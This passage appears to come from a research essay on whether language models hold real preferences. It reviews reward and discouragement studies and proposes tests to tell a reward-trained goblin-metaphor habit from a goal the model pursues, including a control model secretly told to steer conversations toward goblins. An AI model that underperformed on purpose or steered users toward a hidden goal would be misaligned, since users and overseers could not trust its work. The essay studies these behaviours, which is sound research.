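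The link with choice is solid, but it adds little to the consistency already known from pairwise comparisons, because asking a model to rate two tasks is similar to asking it to choose between them. The link with quality is more interesting because it connects a rating to the work itself. However, the tasks differ, and a model may give high ratings to the tasks it expects to do well. Ratings of mastery and lack of fear had a correlation of 0.80 with overall motivation, which gives this reading some support. Someone who is good at arithmetic and bad at drawing might report more enthusiasm for arithmetic and do it better, but the enthusiasm need not be the cause. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the reward.

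Nahum and colleagues similarly put a sentence in front of the task. Promising the model $1,000 raised its reported motivation and made it more likely to choose the task. Such encouragement didn't consistently improve the work, but discouragement did make it worse. In one case, they told the model that the task was probably too difficult and "there is no point in trying hard". That is close to an instruction to try less, just as the plea in the essay competition was an instruction to try more.

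The two studies' results are therefore more alike than their conclusions suggest. In both, telling a model how hard to try changes the quality of its work. Offering it something it supposedly wants changes what it says and chooses, but has little reliable effect on the quality of its work. The exception is the harmful cause, where an outcome did affect quality, which the reversed competition would help to explain.

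### Testing whether a model wants goblins

A fair test of whether a small habit motivates other behaviour should involve the habit itself, not choices about lives or charities. OpenAI's models are good candidates because the company has explained that their habit of using creature metaphors arose from a reward for a playful style. The test needs a model with the habit, such as GPT-5.5 without the instruction that suppresses it, an earlier model without the habit, and a version of that earlier model with secret instructions to get goblins into the conversation by any means. If the test can't detect a goal in the model instructed to pursue one, a null result from GPT-5.5 would be no evidence that it lacks one.

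The researcher asks the model to explain a software fault and tells it that a checklist will score the explanation out of ten, minus zero, one or five points for every creature, such as a goblin, that it mentions. Mentions that continue despite a penalty aren't enough to show a preference, since habits can persist even when they are penalised. It is more revealing to compare the one-point and five-point penalties. Slips should be about as common under both, whereas a model that likes goblins might accept losing one point but would rarely accept losing five. The researcher then returns the draft with the creature underlined and asks for a final version. A model that mentioned the creature by accident will delete it, but one that wanted it there may keep it when the penalty is low.

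A researcher can test whether the model creates occasions for its favoured answer by having it talk for ten turns with a simulated user about a dull subject such as tax. Raters who don't know which model they are reading record whether the conversation moves towards folklore, fantasy or games, who moved it there, and whether this happened before any creature appeared. A habit of mentioning goblins can put one into a sentence about tax, but it would give the model no reason to steer the conversation towards fantasy several turns earlier. If the earlier model does this in 2 per cent of conversations, the researcher would need about 1,100 conversations with each model to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 4 per cent.

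**Banning the word.** The prompt forbids only the word "goblin". As with GPT-4o's switch from 42 to 37, a rise in "gremlin" is not evidence of a preference if deleting "goblin" and rescaling the other probabilities would produce the same rise. Descriptions such as "a small green creature that lives in caves" would be stronger evidence if they were almost absent before the ban. Naming a word in a prompt can make related words more likely, so the earlier model should receive the same ban for comparison.

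| Test | Only a sharpened distribution | A tic | A motivating preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for each mention | Mentions drop when the prompt discourages them; the amount hardly matters | Some slips at any fine, deleted on revision | Mentions fall as the fine rises; some survive revision when it is low |
| Long conversation on a dull subject | No more steering than in the earlier model | No more steering than in the earlier model | The model moves towards subjects where goblins fit |
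| Ban on the word "goblin" | Other creatures fill the gap roughly in proportion to their old probabilities | The same, with an occasional forbidden "goblin" | Roundabout descriptions that were very rare before |

A weak preference might not show up in any of these tests. The researcher could look for one by telling the model that two drafts have the same score, that one contains a metaphor about a creature and the other a metaphor about the weather, and asking which to send. The model should see only these descriptions, because if it saw the drafts, it could pick whichever text it found more probable. Choosing the creature every time, whichever draft was described first, would be about as much evidence of a preference as choosing the green scarf. A follower of Samuelson would accept that as a preference, but an interpretationist would want the choice to help explain other things the model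 does.

Steering could also be a trained routine, like ending stories with weddings. If GPT-5.5 did move conversations towards folklore, the next test would be to have the user say they can't stand fantasy. A routine would probably continue as before or stop, while a model that wanted to talk about goblins might try a different approach, such as asking about local place names.

OpenAI is best placed to run these tests, because it can check which conversations its reward covered. Outside researchers could check the method by training two copies of an open model. They would reward the first copy for a playful style in which goblins happen to appear, and the second whenever the *user* mentions a goblin, however the model brings that about. If the tests work, the researchers should find steering in the second copy and only a verbal habit in the first.
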